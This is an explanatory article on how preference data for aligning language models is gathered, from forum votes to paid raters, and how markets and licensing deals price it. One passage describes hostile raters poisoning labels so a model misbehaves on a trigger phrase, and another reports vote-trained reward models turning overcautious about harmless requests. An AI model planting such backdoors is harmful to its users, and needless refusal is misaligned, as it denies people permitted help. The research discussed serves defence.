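# How markets for human-written text change the supply and quality of AI alignment data

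## What alignment data is and where it comes from

Alignment data is what AI developers use to teach a language model how to behave. It includes human judgements of the model's replies, sample replies for the model to imitate, and written criteria for grading. The best-known kind, preference data, records which of two or more replies was judged better. It comes from votes on public forums, people paid to compare replies, chatbot users, and other AI models. Since 2023, a market has grown up around much of this material. Companies that host forums sell licences to their archives and close the interfaces that once let anyone copy them, while specialist vendors supply human judgements under contract.

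### From predicting text to answering questions

A lab, meaning any company or group that trains AI models, begins with pretraining. It gathers a very large amount of text and trains the model to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge but tends to continue a question instead of answering it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training a Llama 3.1 model further, replied in two sentences with Bush's name and the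 dates of his two terms.

That further training is called post-training, and alignment data is the data used for it. The simplest kind is a sample reply: a person writes a good answer to a prompt, and the lab trains the model to reproduce it token by token, much as in pretraining. Preference data records only that one reply was preferred to another, so it gives the model no ideal answer to copy. Lambert points out that the preferred reply may be wrong, since every reply on offer may have been wrong. Preference data is attractive because judging replies is far easier than writing them. Many people who could not explain compound interest well can tell which of two explanations is clearer.

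Grading criteria describe what a good reply must contain. One rubric in Lambert's book is for a prompt in which a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. The rubric's ten items combine hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) with softer principles such as clarity. Another model can mark replies against the list.

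Whether data counts as pretraining text or alignment data depends more on how it is used than on where it comes from. For example, a lab can use answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, as pretraining text by training a model to predict their words, and it can use the votes on those answers as preference data. So a platform, the company that hosts the answers and controls access to them, may be selling both in one deal.

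A small amount of alignment data can have a large effect. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from its earlier model GPT-3. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts with sample replies, 33,000 with ranked replies, and 31,000 with no human labels. People who compared the models' replies preferred those from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Judges who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

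Training recipes have grown since then. Tülu 3 used about a million sample replies, most of them machine-written, and about a million preference pairs. By 2026 labs were also putting much of their effort into reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check, such as mathematics, so human preference is now one of several inputs to training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company still engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

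### One preference pair, step by step

In a prompt that Lambert uses to illustrate style, a user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. Reply A acknowledges that this sounds stressful, then suggests one practice run and a rest. Reply B tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. If a rater (a person paid to compare, score or write replies) picks A, the prompt, the two replies and the label "A" make up one preference pair.

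From many thousands of such pairs the lab trains a reward model. This is usually a language model whose last layer engineers have replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number, the score. The scores have no natural unit. What connects them to the labels is a formula that goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

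Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies, and exp is the exponential function. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same result as scores of 102 and 101. If the scores are equal, the formula gives even odds. When A scores 1 point higher, people prefer it about 73% of the time. This rises to about 88% for a gap of 2 and about 95% for a gap of 3.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. Suppose the model already scores A one point above B. A new label for A changes little because the model already gave that label a high probability. Under the standard training rule, a label for B pulls the gap the other way about 2.7 times as hard (0.73 against 0.27), whatever the person's reason for choosing B. Once a reward model is mostly right, each mistaken label therefore moves it more than each correct one,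 and the correct labels prevail because there are more of them.

Raters disagree even when they label honestly. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine replies at a time, which gave six to 36 pairs per prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues found that two raters agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. (This figure is close to the 73% above only by coincidence. If every pair had the same score gap and raters judged independently, 72.6% agreement would imply a gap of about 1.6.) *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies Lambert's book lists some of the many things the formula leaves out: preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and have many dimensions, which the reward model reduces to one number.

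In the last step, the model that the lab wants to improve generates replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the model from straying too far from where it started. Because the reward model stood in for the raters, OpenAI could use 31,000 prompts without human labels. Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the same kind of pairs. In both cases, a modest number of judgements shapes a very large number of replies, so it matters a lot whose judgements they are. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT follows "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers, rather than human values in any broader sense.

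### Who holds the data, and who earns from it

Forum votes were an early substitute for expensive human feedback. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, turned to Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia's edit history because high-quality human data may be expensive and therefore scarce. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, later built about 15 million preference pairs from Stack Exchange by pairing answers to the same question and treating the one with more net votes as preferred. When a lab pays for a platform's archive, the platform receives the fee, and the contributors who wrote the answers and cast the votes usually earn nothing. They also may not know what their votes are used for. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) says that social media users "unknowingly become the 'raters'".

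Paid raters are the source of alignment data that most resembles an ordinary labour market. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract today as worth around $500,000, with the vendor delivering comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. The vendor pays the raters out of that fee. The contract often forbids the lab to release openly what it makes from the data.

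Users of a lab's chatbot supply judgements when they rate a reply thumbs up or down, or choose between two replies shown side by side. The lab keeps these records and pays nobody for them. They can be weak evidence. ChatGPT once gave Lambert a choice between two replies that were very similar in content. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) expected companies to turn to this free data anyway because of cost, and warned that it could be biased or even poisoned.

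AI feedback consists of preference labels made by a model instead of a person, often by judging replies against written principles. Lambert puts the 2026 price of an AI label at under a cent, and that of a human label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars. The lab holds the labels and pays for computing or pays the company that runs the judging model. It pays no raters, although people may still have written the principles. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias.

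The public does not know how much each source contributes to the leading models. According to Lambert, as of 2026 nobody had released an open model together with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect that data.

### Careless, self-interested and hostile labels

A label can be misleading for largely unrelated reasons. In the example of the panicking user, the record might show B, the blunt reply, as the winner.

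A label is careless if the rater clicked without reading. Casper and colleagues noted that labs often pay evaluators per example, which gives the evaluators a reason to cut corners.

Perhaps the rater knew that A would help this user more, but chose B to push the model toward being terse with everyone, which is how the rater wants chatbots to be. That label is self-interested, but the rater doesn't want to break the model and may even care about it a good deal.

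A rater may also want the model to fail. They could choose the worse reply whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, so that the finished model misbehaves in response to that phrase and looks normal otherwise. Such labels are hostile, and putting corrupt examples into training data to change a model's behavior is called poisoning.

A fourth rater chose B because they actually thought it was better. A lab that filters out this disagreement as error makes its data narrower. All four choices look the same in the dataset, and the reward model's training treats them the same.

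Random errors from careless labelling only partly cancel out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the raters with the least consistent answers from two existing datasets of human feedback. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful then flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers think laziness is only part of the explanation, because conscientious people also answer questions on which they have no opinion.

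The share of bad labels is harder to establish. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that an automatic tool flagged 39% of the 321,600 pairs in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons, as possibly mislabelled. Many of the flagged labels may be honest minority opinions if the raters disagreed as often as OpenAI's, who agreed on fewer than three comparisons in four.

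Checks for careless raters can miss self-interested ones. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) model a self-interested rater as someone who answers according to a false set of preferences, chosen so that the trained model ends up closer to the rater's true preferences. Asking the same question twice is a sensible way to find careless raters, but it would not expose a rater who sticks to one false set of preferences, because that rater can be as consistent as an honest one. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead try to design the rule that combines the labels so that lying gains the rater little.

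That remedy assumes that honest labels could also help raters get what they want from the model. This is not true of a saboteur, so defences against hostile labels try to limit the damage that a given number of corrupt pairs can do. These defences are less developed than those against accidental errors. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) distinguishes random noise, which comes from mistakes and limited expertise, from deliberate label flipping, and identifies a gap in research on deliberate flipping where the lab has collected its data in advance.

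Payment can affect each of these failures, as well as how much alignment data is available. A fee might persuade people to supply archives and working hours that they would not have given away. It might also make a forum's text too expensive for smaller labs, or alienate the contributors who wrote it for free. Buyers can pay for judgements from many kinds of people, or only for the cheapest ones. Wages may encourage workers to take care or to rush. The more widely people use a model, the more someone can gain by supplying dishonest data to steer it.

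## Preferences read from forum votes

When a platform licenses its archive to a lab, the licence can include the votes as well as the text. In 2024, Stack Overflow, the programming site of the Stack Exchange network, advertised its paid interface as offering over 58 million questions and answers "with feedback signals from users and moderators". Reddit licenses its data to Google and OpenAI, and in 2025 it sued Anthropic, which has no such licence. According to Fortune's *why reddit sued anthropic* (2025), the lawsuit cites a 2021 paper co-authored by Anthropic's chief executive as describing Reddit's forums as a source of high-quality training data. The paper is by Askell and colleagues, and FindLaw reports that the complaint quotes its sentence on the benefits of preference data from Reddit comments.

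How much the votes are worth to a lab depends on what a model can learn from them.

### From vote counts to preference pairs

Askell and colleagues gave every Stack Exchange answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer

An answer with a negative vote count got −1. Suppose one answer has 7 upvotes and the asker accepted it, while another answer to the same question has 1 upvote. The first scores log₂(8) + 1 = 4 and the second log₂(2) = 1, so they form a preference pair in which the first is the better reply. Because of the logarithm, each further point takes about twice as many votes. Scores are also rounded, so answers with 7 and 9 upvotes both score 3 and don't form a pair, because the researchers paired only answers with different scores.

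The choice of formula can reverse which answer is labeled as preferred. For WorldPM, Wang and colleagues subtracted downvotes from upvotes and counted the asker's acceptance as one more upvote. If an accepted answer has 7 upvotes, a rival has 9, and neither has any downvotes, the accepted answer wins 4 to 3 under the 2021 formula but loses 8 to 9 under the WorldPM rule. The rules differ in how much weight the asker, who knows whether the answer solved the problem, should have relative to everyone else who read the page, and neither is wrong.

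On Reddit, which has no accepted answers, Askell and colleagues paired comment threads that differed only in their last comment, and labelled the thread whose last comment had more upvotes as better. They used only subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that they thought had the best data, such as askscience and Showerthoughts. They also made pairs from Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism. In total, they had 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia.

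They used the pairs for "preference model pretraining" (preference models are also called reward models). This extra stage comes between ordinary pretraining and training on a lab's own, much smaller set of preference pairs. When the final stage used only 500 pairs, models above roughly a billion parameters did clearly better if they had gone through the extra stage. With 5,000 pairs, the benefit was smaller.

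In that experiment, the models did better on the final task when the researchers discarded the forum's ranking and first trained them only to tell "good" text from "bad". Final accuracy was about 5 points higher with 500 pairs and 2 points higher with 5,000. The researchers suspected that a forum's ranking differs from the one the final task requires, so the model has to unlearn it. They tested this idea on made-up symbols with an arbitrary ranking. When they scrambled the first-stage ranking enough, the models did worse than they would have without that stage.

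### Early comments have a head start

A comment that appears an hour after the original post reaches more readers than one that appears the next day, so its higher score may reflect exposure alone. Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford designed the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (2023) to address this problem. It contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, on subjects such as cooking, engineering and law. A comment counts as preferred only if it appeared after the other comment in its pair and still scored higher.

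Suppose a comment posted at nine in the morning has 60 points and one posted at three in the afternoon has 40. The earlier comment may have scored higher only because it had six more hours of readers, so the researchers discarded such pairs. They kept pairs in which the later comment scored higher despite having less time to collect votes. This rule also discards pairs in which the earlier comment scored higher because it was better.

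The rule also does not correct for the influence of earlier votes. Reddit shows readers a comment's score, and a high score makes further upvotes more likely, so the dataset's makers warn that their labels may differ from what people would choose if they voted independently. A model trained on all 18 subreddits predicted the preferred comment 72–73% of the time, but the makers expect a model trained on one subreddit to perform poorly on an unrelated one.

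Most methods also ignore the margin of victory. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, give an example from the Stanford data. Someone who had made a cheesecake with half the sugar asked whether others did the same, and wondered why recipes contain so much. Four comments had 101, 15, 14 and 9 votes. A plain label treats 15 against 14 exactly like 101 against 9. Cho and colleagues replaced it with a probability:

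target = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two vote counts, and c sets how many votes it takes to move the target away from one half. With c = 1, the target is 0.91 when the counts are 101 and 9, and 0.52 when they are 15 and 14.

On a general test set, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way beat its starting version in 55% of comparisons, against 33% with plain labels. Much of that gain probably came from softer labels of any kind, since a rival method that ignores the vote counts and assumes that a fixed share of labels is wrong reached 52%. With a smaller model, vote-based targets gained only about one point over plain labels. The formula also assumes that each voter chose between the two comments, whereas Reddit users can vote on either, both or neither. When Wang and colleagues sorted Stack Exchange pairs by vote gap, they found no consistent advantage in wide margins.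 Pairs one or two votes apart trained a reward model about as well as pairs 11 or more apart.

### What a vote measures

People can vote for different reasons, as the cheesecake thread shows. The comment with 101 votes explained that sugar balances the richness of the other ingredients. The one with 15 votes mostly agreed with the original poster ("I always cut the sugar in half"), and it outscored a pastry chef's comment, which had 9. Some readers were presumably rewarding an explanation, and others were saying that they also cut the sugar.

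Votes can favour one answer over another even when the mathematics in both is sound, as in a pair in the WorldPM training data from the mathematics board of Stack Exchange. A user asked whether every continuous function on the fractions extends to a continuous function on all the real numbers. The answer with 16 votes said no and gave a function that jumps at the square root of 2, which is not a fraction. The answer with 6 votes opened with "Yes" and then stated the exact condition under which an extension exists. The first answered the question as asked, and a reward model trained on this pair would learn to favour directness, clarity, or some other difference between the texts.

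*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 317 million judgements of texts in seven fields to compare three ways of predicting which texts people reward: checks that a program can run, written criteria that a language model scores, and a model trained directly on the texts and outcomes. The measure is AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser, so random guessing scores 0.5. For accepted answers on the mathematics board, automatic correctness checks reached at most 0.55, while written criteria, such as whether every inference is warranted, reached about 0.65.

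People on a mathematics forum may still care about errors. Perhaps most of the competing answers are correct, so correctness rarely decides between them. Programs may also miss mistakes in informal proofs. But a lab that used acceptance as a stand-in for correctness would also be selecting for many other qualities.

Spangher and colleagues also found that community votes were harder to reduce to written criteria than expert judges' choices. For stories, the criteria captured only 57% of what the trained model could predict about readers' votes, but missed nothing measurable in experts' best-of lists. This is a reason to buy votes, since a lab can't recover the missing part by writing a better rubric. But some of what makes votes predictable has little to do with quality. On a Reddit forum for short stories, the trained model's AUC fell from 0.79 to about 0.74 when the researchers removed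 features they judged spurious.

Votes can also affect later votes. *Good Question!* (2026), which reports an experiment with randomly assigned upvotes on Stack Overflow, points out that an upvote rewards the author and affects how prominently the site displays the post. One upvote on a question is worth 10 reputation points, and the median author in the sample had 15. An early upvote, deserved or not, can therefore bring in readers who cast later votes. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, notes, citing earlier research, that upvotes also depend on how a comment is written and what behaviour a community rewards. Upvotes are best read as approval from the people who saw the post. *The Language of Approval* (2025) treats Reddit scores this way, as a reaction that doesn't guarantee accuracy or quality.

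### WorldPM: 15 million pairs

WorldPM is the largest published test, among the studies here, of whether a reward model trained on votes is poor at judging anything else. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, first took 800,000 pairs from each of Quora, Reddit and Stack Exchange and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on each set. They then measured how often the reward models picked the better of two replies in tests unrelated to forums, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

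| Test | Stack Exchange | Its mathematics board only | Quora | Reddit | ArmoRM (an existing open reward model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users' choices (PPE-Human) | 62.8 | 62.9 | 60.2 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| Questions with known answers (PPE-Objective) | 62.1 | 62.0 | 57.7 | 59.4 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 66.1 | 59.5 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 69.0 | 77.0 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.9 | 60.7 | 75.4 |

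The last three rows are broader benchmarks that mix chat, reasoning and safety. Stack Exchange beat Quora and Reddit on every test, and ArmoRM on two. The mathematics board alone did about as well as the whole network, even at predicting which replies chatbot users would like. The skill that transfers is probably judging whether a reply addresses the question and is coherent, since it can't be knowledge of the subject. This transfer is hard to reconcile with the Stanford warning about unrelated subreddits, unless Stack Exchange's boards share a standard that Reddit's do not.

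Archives differ a lot in value, and Reddit's 55.1% on chatbot users' choices is barely better than guessing. A lab can make up part of the difference by filtering. When Wang and colleagues discarded the Quora pairs whose labels contradicted a strong reward model's ranking, Quora's score on RewardBench rose from 69.0 to 85.4, slightly above unfiltered Stack Exchange. The same filter helped Stack Exchange much less. The researchers opposed such filtering, however, because it replaces the voters' preferences with the filter's. They found that a model trained on the discarded Stack Exchange pairs learned roughly the opposite preferences, and took this as evidence that those votes were genuine. But random labels would give the same result, because the filter discards only the labels that contradict its ranking, and a model trained on those labels will learn the ranking in reverse.

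For the main experiment they used about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They tracked the loss, which is higher the less probability a reward model gave to the correct or chosen label. Three patterns emerged:

- On replies with planted flaws, such as factual errors or fluent text that missed the point, loss fell steadily with more data at every model size.
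- On questions with known answers, in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, the 72-billion model improved across the board. The 7-billion model improved weakly on some tests and got worse on harder ones, and the smallest did not improve on any.
- On subjective preference, loss soon levelled off or even rose. The test labels here came from users of the Chatbot Arena website, from trained annotators and from GPT-4. The 72-billion model did no better than the 7-billion one.

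The first result best addresses the worry about correctness. Across millions of pairs, voters penalize errors often enough for a model to learn to spot them, though they may be rewarding other things too.

### Why more votes did not improve subjective judgement

Wang and colleagues attribute the third result largely to style. Early in training, the reward model used length as a shortcut. It was right on 82% of pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. With more data, accuracy rose on the pairs where the shorter answer won and held steady on the others, so the model came to depend less on length. But Chatbot Arena users and GPT-4 tend to rate long, heavily formatted replies highly, so a reward model that has stopped rewarding length will match their judgments less often.

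Two further results support this. After the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model outperformed the 7-billion one, except on GPT-4's labels. They also used the reward models to choose the best of 256 replies and had automatic judges grade the choices. Results kept improving up to about 10 million pairs when the judge was instructed to look for concise answers, but the larger model peaked at 0.6 million pairs when the judge was told only to pick the best reply "from a human perspective".

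This explanation is incomplete. Adjusting for style made almost no difference on the trained annotators' labels, where the loss also failed to fall as the number of votes grew. Wang and colleagues call this an open question. Disagreement among people may account for some of it. If judges split 60 to 40 over a pair, a reward model that predicts this split exactly still has an average loss of 0.67, barely below the 0.69 it would get from guessing, so the loss on such pairs has little room to fall. But disagreement could only explain a loss that stays flat, and some of the losses rose.

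The test labels are also open to question. In one Chatbot Arena case that the researchers reproduce, the user preferred a false proof to a correct refutation. The vote-trained model scored the refutation higher, which counts as an error on the benchmark because it disagrees with the user's choice.

People who vote on a technical answer often judge it by a shared standard, so more votes bring a model trained on them closer to that standard. There may be no shared standard for how much an assistant should say, or how gently. In that case, more votes from the same forum only measure that forum's taste more precisely, which the chatbot's users may not share. A lab that wants to know what its users prefer has to ask them or people like them.

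None of the three subjective tests was about moral values, so the result leaves open whether votes carry information about them. In the 2021 experiments, pretraining on votes and edits also helped models that later learned moral judgements from a few labelled examples. However, Wang and colleagues found that with more votes, their reward models became more cautious about harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a game. The people voting on Stack Exchange answers were not deciding how cautious an assistant should be, which is a question of values.

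### What votes add to other preference data

A lab would rarely use votes alone. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the 72-billion-parameter model on ordinary preference datasets, with and without first training it on the 15 million vote pairs. The table shows accuracy after adjusting for style.

| Test | 7,000 pairs | Votes, then 7,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs | Votes, then 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
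| Mathematics (PPE) | 69.9 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 60.8 | 69.3 | 72.2 | 73.5 |
| Appealing but flawed replies (OffsetBias) | 83.1 | 89.8 | 87.9 | 87.5 |
| Chatbot users' choices (PPE-Human) | 64.8 | 66.7 | 68.1 | 68.9 |

On mathematics and code, training on votes and then on 7,000 pairs came most of the way to matching training on 800,000 pairs, and it did better on flawed replies. It also closed more than half the gap on chatbot users' choices, where extra votes had not helped directly. The comparison is rough because the two datasets differ in content as well as size. Still, when a human label costs a dollar or more, votes that can replace even some of those labels are valuable.

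The finished chatbot also benefited. When the Qwen team used a reward model first trained on forum votes for reinforcement learning, scores on the team's internal tests rose from 56.6 to 64.5 for code, from 61.2 to 66.2 for following instructions and from 73.5 to 78.1 for creative writing. Scores for mathematics and open questions rose less.

Wang and colleagues note that labs can now check most mathematics and code with software, and need reward models mainly for subjective questions. Votes help least on those questions, which makes them less valuable. Most of the gains in the table also shrink once there are 800,000 other pairs to train on, so an archive of votes is most useful to a lab with little preference data of its own. Such a lab may also be the least able to afford a licence.

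## Why text is hard to price, and what licensing deals buy

How much a lab pays for an archive of votes depends on what the votes can teach a model, whether the seller can keep non-payers from using it, and what the buyer already has.

### Nonrival and excludable

Training a model on a set of forum answers doesn't use them up, so many labs can use the same answers at once. Economists call such a good nonrival. An hour of a rater's time is rival, because a rater comparing replies for one lab can't spend that hour doing the same for another. The labels the rater produces are nonrival, like the forum answers.

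A good is excludable if its holder can stop people who do not pay from using it. Text on an open web page is barely excludable, since a program can easily copy it. A login or a paid interface makes it more excludable. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) describes data as only partially excludable, because a holder can restrict access but copies are easy to make.

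Suppose a dataset of preference pairs costs 10 to make and is worth 8 to each of three labs. No lab will fund it alone, since it would spend 10 to gain 8. Together, though, the three labs value it at 24. A seller who can exclude non-payers can make the dataset and charge each lab 4. The seller collects 12, which covers the cost, and each lab gains 4. If copying is free, the other two labs copy from the first one to buy, and the seller collects 8 at most. A seller who foresees this never makes the dataset, and the seller and labs forgo a combined net gain of 14.

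Exclusion also keeps out some users who could benefit from the dataset at no cost to anyone else. If the dataset is worth 2 to a university group and the price is 4, the group goes without. A discount would solve this, provided the seller can tell which buyers are poor and can stop them from passing the data on.

Jones and Tonetti studied this problem for a whole economy in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020). Because every firm can use the same data at once, wide sharing brings large gains, but a firm that owns data may hoard it for fear that a competitor will use it to displace the firm. In the example, the dataset might be worth 20 to a lab that had it to itself and 8 to each lab if all three had it. If the two rivals offer 5 each, the owner would get 8 + 5 + 5 = 18 from sharing, so it keeps the data to itself, although sharing would be worth 24 to the three labs combined. Jones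 and Tonetti found that giving consumers the rights to their own data can lead to a nearly optimal outcome, because consumers weigh their privacy against the income from selling to all interested buyers.

Most licences for AI training data are non-exclusive, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, so platforms mostly act like the seller who charges each lab 4. But the example justifies a price only for data that nobody would otherwise make. Contributors wrote most of the answers on today's forums, and cast the votes, before any lab offered to pay. A fee for those posts only determines who may use them and who earns from them. It can affect supply only through new posts, by changing the site or how people contribute to it.

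### Judging data before buying it

A buyer can't judge data without seeing it, but once they see it, they can copy it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox. In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow described the same problem for information in general. It is especially severe for data because inspecting a dataset can give the buyer a perfect copy, while inspecting a machine gives them only some knowledge of it.

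If sellers respond by hiding their data, good datasets may disappear from the market. Suppose half the datasets are worth 10 to a lab and half are worth 2, and the lab can't tell them apart. It will pay at most 6, the average. Sellers who spent 7 collecting a good dataset then withdraw, and once the lab realises that only bad ones are left, it offers at most 2. Economists call this adverse selection. Preference pairs are particularly exposed to it because a careless label looks the same as a careful one.

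*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) proposes that buyers estimate a dataset's value by training small models on part of it and extrapolating to the full dataset and a larger model. For forum votes, this estimate could be wrong. In the WorldPM experiments, a lab that tested the data on the smallest model would have rejected data that helped the largest model judge responses to questions with known answers.

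Buyers also can't tell by inspecting a dataset whether the seller has the right to sell it. Jia and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% had no licence information, and more than half of the licences that did appear were wrong. A buyer may therefore pay for a dataset and still face a claim from someone whose permission the seller never sought.

Data made to order avoids much of the paradox. When a vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches, the lab can examine the first batch before raters have produced the rest. The vendor loses little by showing the lab that batch, since the lab is paying for it anyway and other labs may want different prompts.

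Public forums face a different problem. A lab can read the whole site before signing anything, and may already have a copy. The platform therefore has to sell something else, such as legal permission to use the text, a fast and orderly feed, or access to future posts.

### Why one person's text fetches little

Suppose two people answer similar programming questions in similar ways. A lab values either person's answers at 10 and both sets together at 11, so once it has one set, the other adds only 1. If the lab bargains with each writer separately, and each expects the other to sell, neither can hold out for more than 1. The lab then pays a total of 2 for answers worth 11 to it. If the writers bargained together and could credibly refuse to sell, they could ask for up to 11.

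As the number of writers grows, so does the gap between what an archive is worth and what the writers would receive in total if each were paid the value that the last one adds. For illustration, suppose text from n similar writers is worth 10 × log₁₀(n), so that ten times as many writers always add 10. For large n, the last writer adds about 4.3/n, so paying all n of them that amount costs about 4.3 in total, regardless of n. But the value of the whole archive rises from 30 with a thousand writers to 60 with a million. Whoever assembles the archive and sells it as a whole can keep the difference.

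*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models why people sell their data for low prices. One person's data reveals something about similar people. If a company can already infer someone's tastes from other people's data, that person has little privacy left to protect and will accept little money for their own data. Each sale lowers the price the next person can get, and in this model people can end up sharing more than is good for them as a group. Economists call such an effect on people outside a transaction an externality. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2022) adds a middleman who buys data from consumers and resells it, and the externality can reduce what the middleman has to pay consumers.

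Both models deal with private information, but forum posts are already public, so the privacy argument applies only loosely here. The redundancy argument fits better. Where voters share a standard, as they often do for technical answers, a lab learns very little from one more vote from the same crowd.

Some data is worth more in combination. A question and its answer may each be worth 1 to a lab alone, but 10 together. Adding either one to the other then raises the value by 9, but the two authors can't both be paid 9 because the pair is worth only 10. Irreplaceable specialists also have a strong bargaining position, which is one reason labs pay experts high hourly rates. Low prices are a problem mainly for people whose contributions resemble many others.

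Even a fair payment may be too small to be worth making. Fischer (2026), in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*, reports that Reddit has more than 27 billion posts and comments. Google's reported fee of $60 million a year comes to about a fifth of a cent per item, far less than it would cost to ask the author for permission. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, suggest that AI agents could make bargaining much cheaper by negotiating for authors, but warn that the agents might collude or fail to coordinate. Cheaper bargaining would still not make a redundant post worth more to the buyer.

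### How labs pay

In place of a standard price, labs and sellers use several forms of payment. The table follows Oderinwale and Kazlauskas.

| Form | What the buyer gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | A book, a music track or a minute of video | HarperCollins books at $5,000 a title, half of it for the author |
| Licence for an archive or feed | Access for a limited time | Reddit and Google, $60 million a year; News Corp and OpenAI, more than $250 million over five years |
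| Service | Labelling, cleaning or checking of data | Scale AI's annotation platforms |
| Commission | New data made to the buyer's specification | Specialist material from experts hired through Mercor |
| Free service in exchange for data | Rights to what users type, granted through the terms of service | Chatbots that learn from conversations |

Preference data appears in most of these rows. Archive licences include votes, raters' comparisons are services or commissions, and a thumbs-up in a chatbot is part of what users give in exchange for free use. Commissions bring in a lot of money. Mercor's revenue was running at $450 million a year, more than twice Reddit's current annualized revenue outside advertising, though Mercor has to pay its experts out of that.

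A flat licence suits a nonrival good in one respect, because a lab that has paid can reuse the archive at no extra cost and has no reason to hold back. The disadvantage is the large upfront payment. *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos* (ykevinzhang, 2026) describes an alternative in which AI companies pay each time they crawl a page. A small lab could then buy a small amount. But because the charge is per crawl, a lab that fetches a page once and trains ten models on it would pay the same as a lab that trains one.

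OpenAI pays News Corp partly in cash and partly in credits for its models. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that a publisher that builds OpenAI's models into its own systems will find it harder to change partners. They also note that free public datasets limit what sellers can charge. For instance, the Stanford collection of Reddit preferences is free to download, so a lab that wants old Reddit votes should pay only for what a licence adds to that collection.

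### Who receives the money

Of the 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, 7 pay the people who created the material. In the other 17, the money goes only to an intermediary such as Reddit, News Corp or the academic publisher Wiley. One exception is the French newspaper *Le Monde*, whose journalists bargained together through their union and obtained a 25% share.

Jia and colleagues collected 73 publicly known deals. The disclosed amounts total $677.3 million, but 57 of the deals disclose no amount. News Corp's contract alone would account for more than a third of the total. Six of the 73 deals mention sharing revenue with the people who generated the data, and only one of those six has a public figure, $2,500.

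The researchers conclude that documented royalties round to zero. Five of the six deals that share revenue don't disclose how much, so the true share could be noticeably larger and still be small. The two counts also measure different things, because a publisher may pay its authors a fixed sum without giving them a share of revenue. Large deals may also differ from small ones.

Both teams include people whose companies stand to gain if labs come to believe that the present deals are unfair or unsustainable. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas work at Open Data Labs, which develops Vana, a network through which people can pool their data and sell access to it. Oala, one of the other paper's two lead authors, is at Brickroad, a start-up that runs a marketplace for AI data. Others can check the counts, which rest on public announcements and press reports. But the prediction by Jia and colleagues that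 the supply of good data will shrink if its creators earn nothing needs evidence about how contributors behave.

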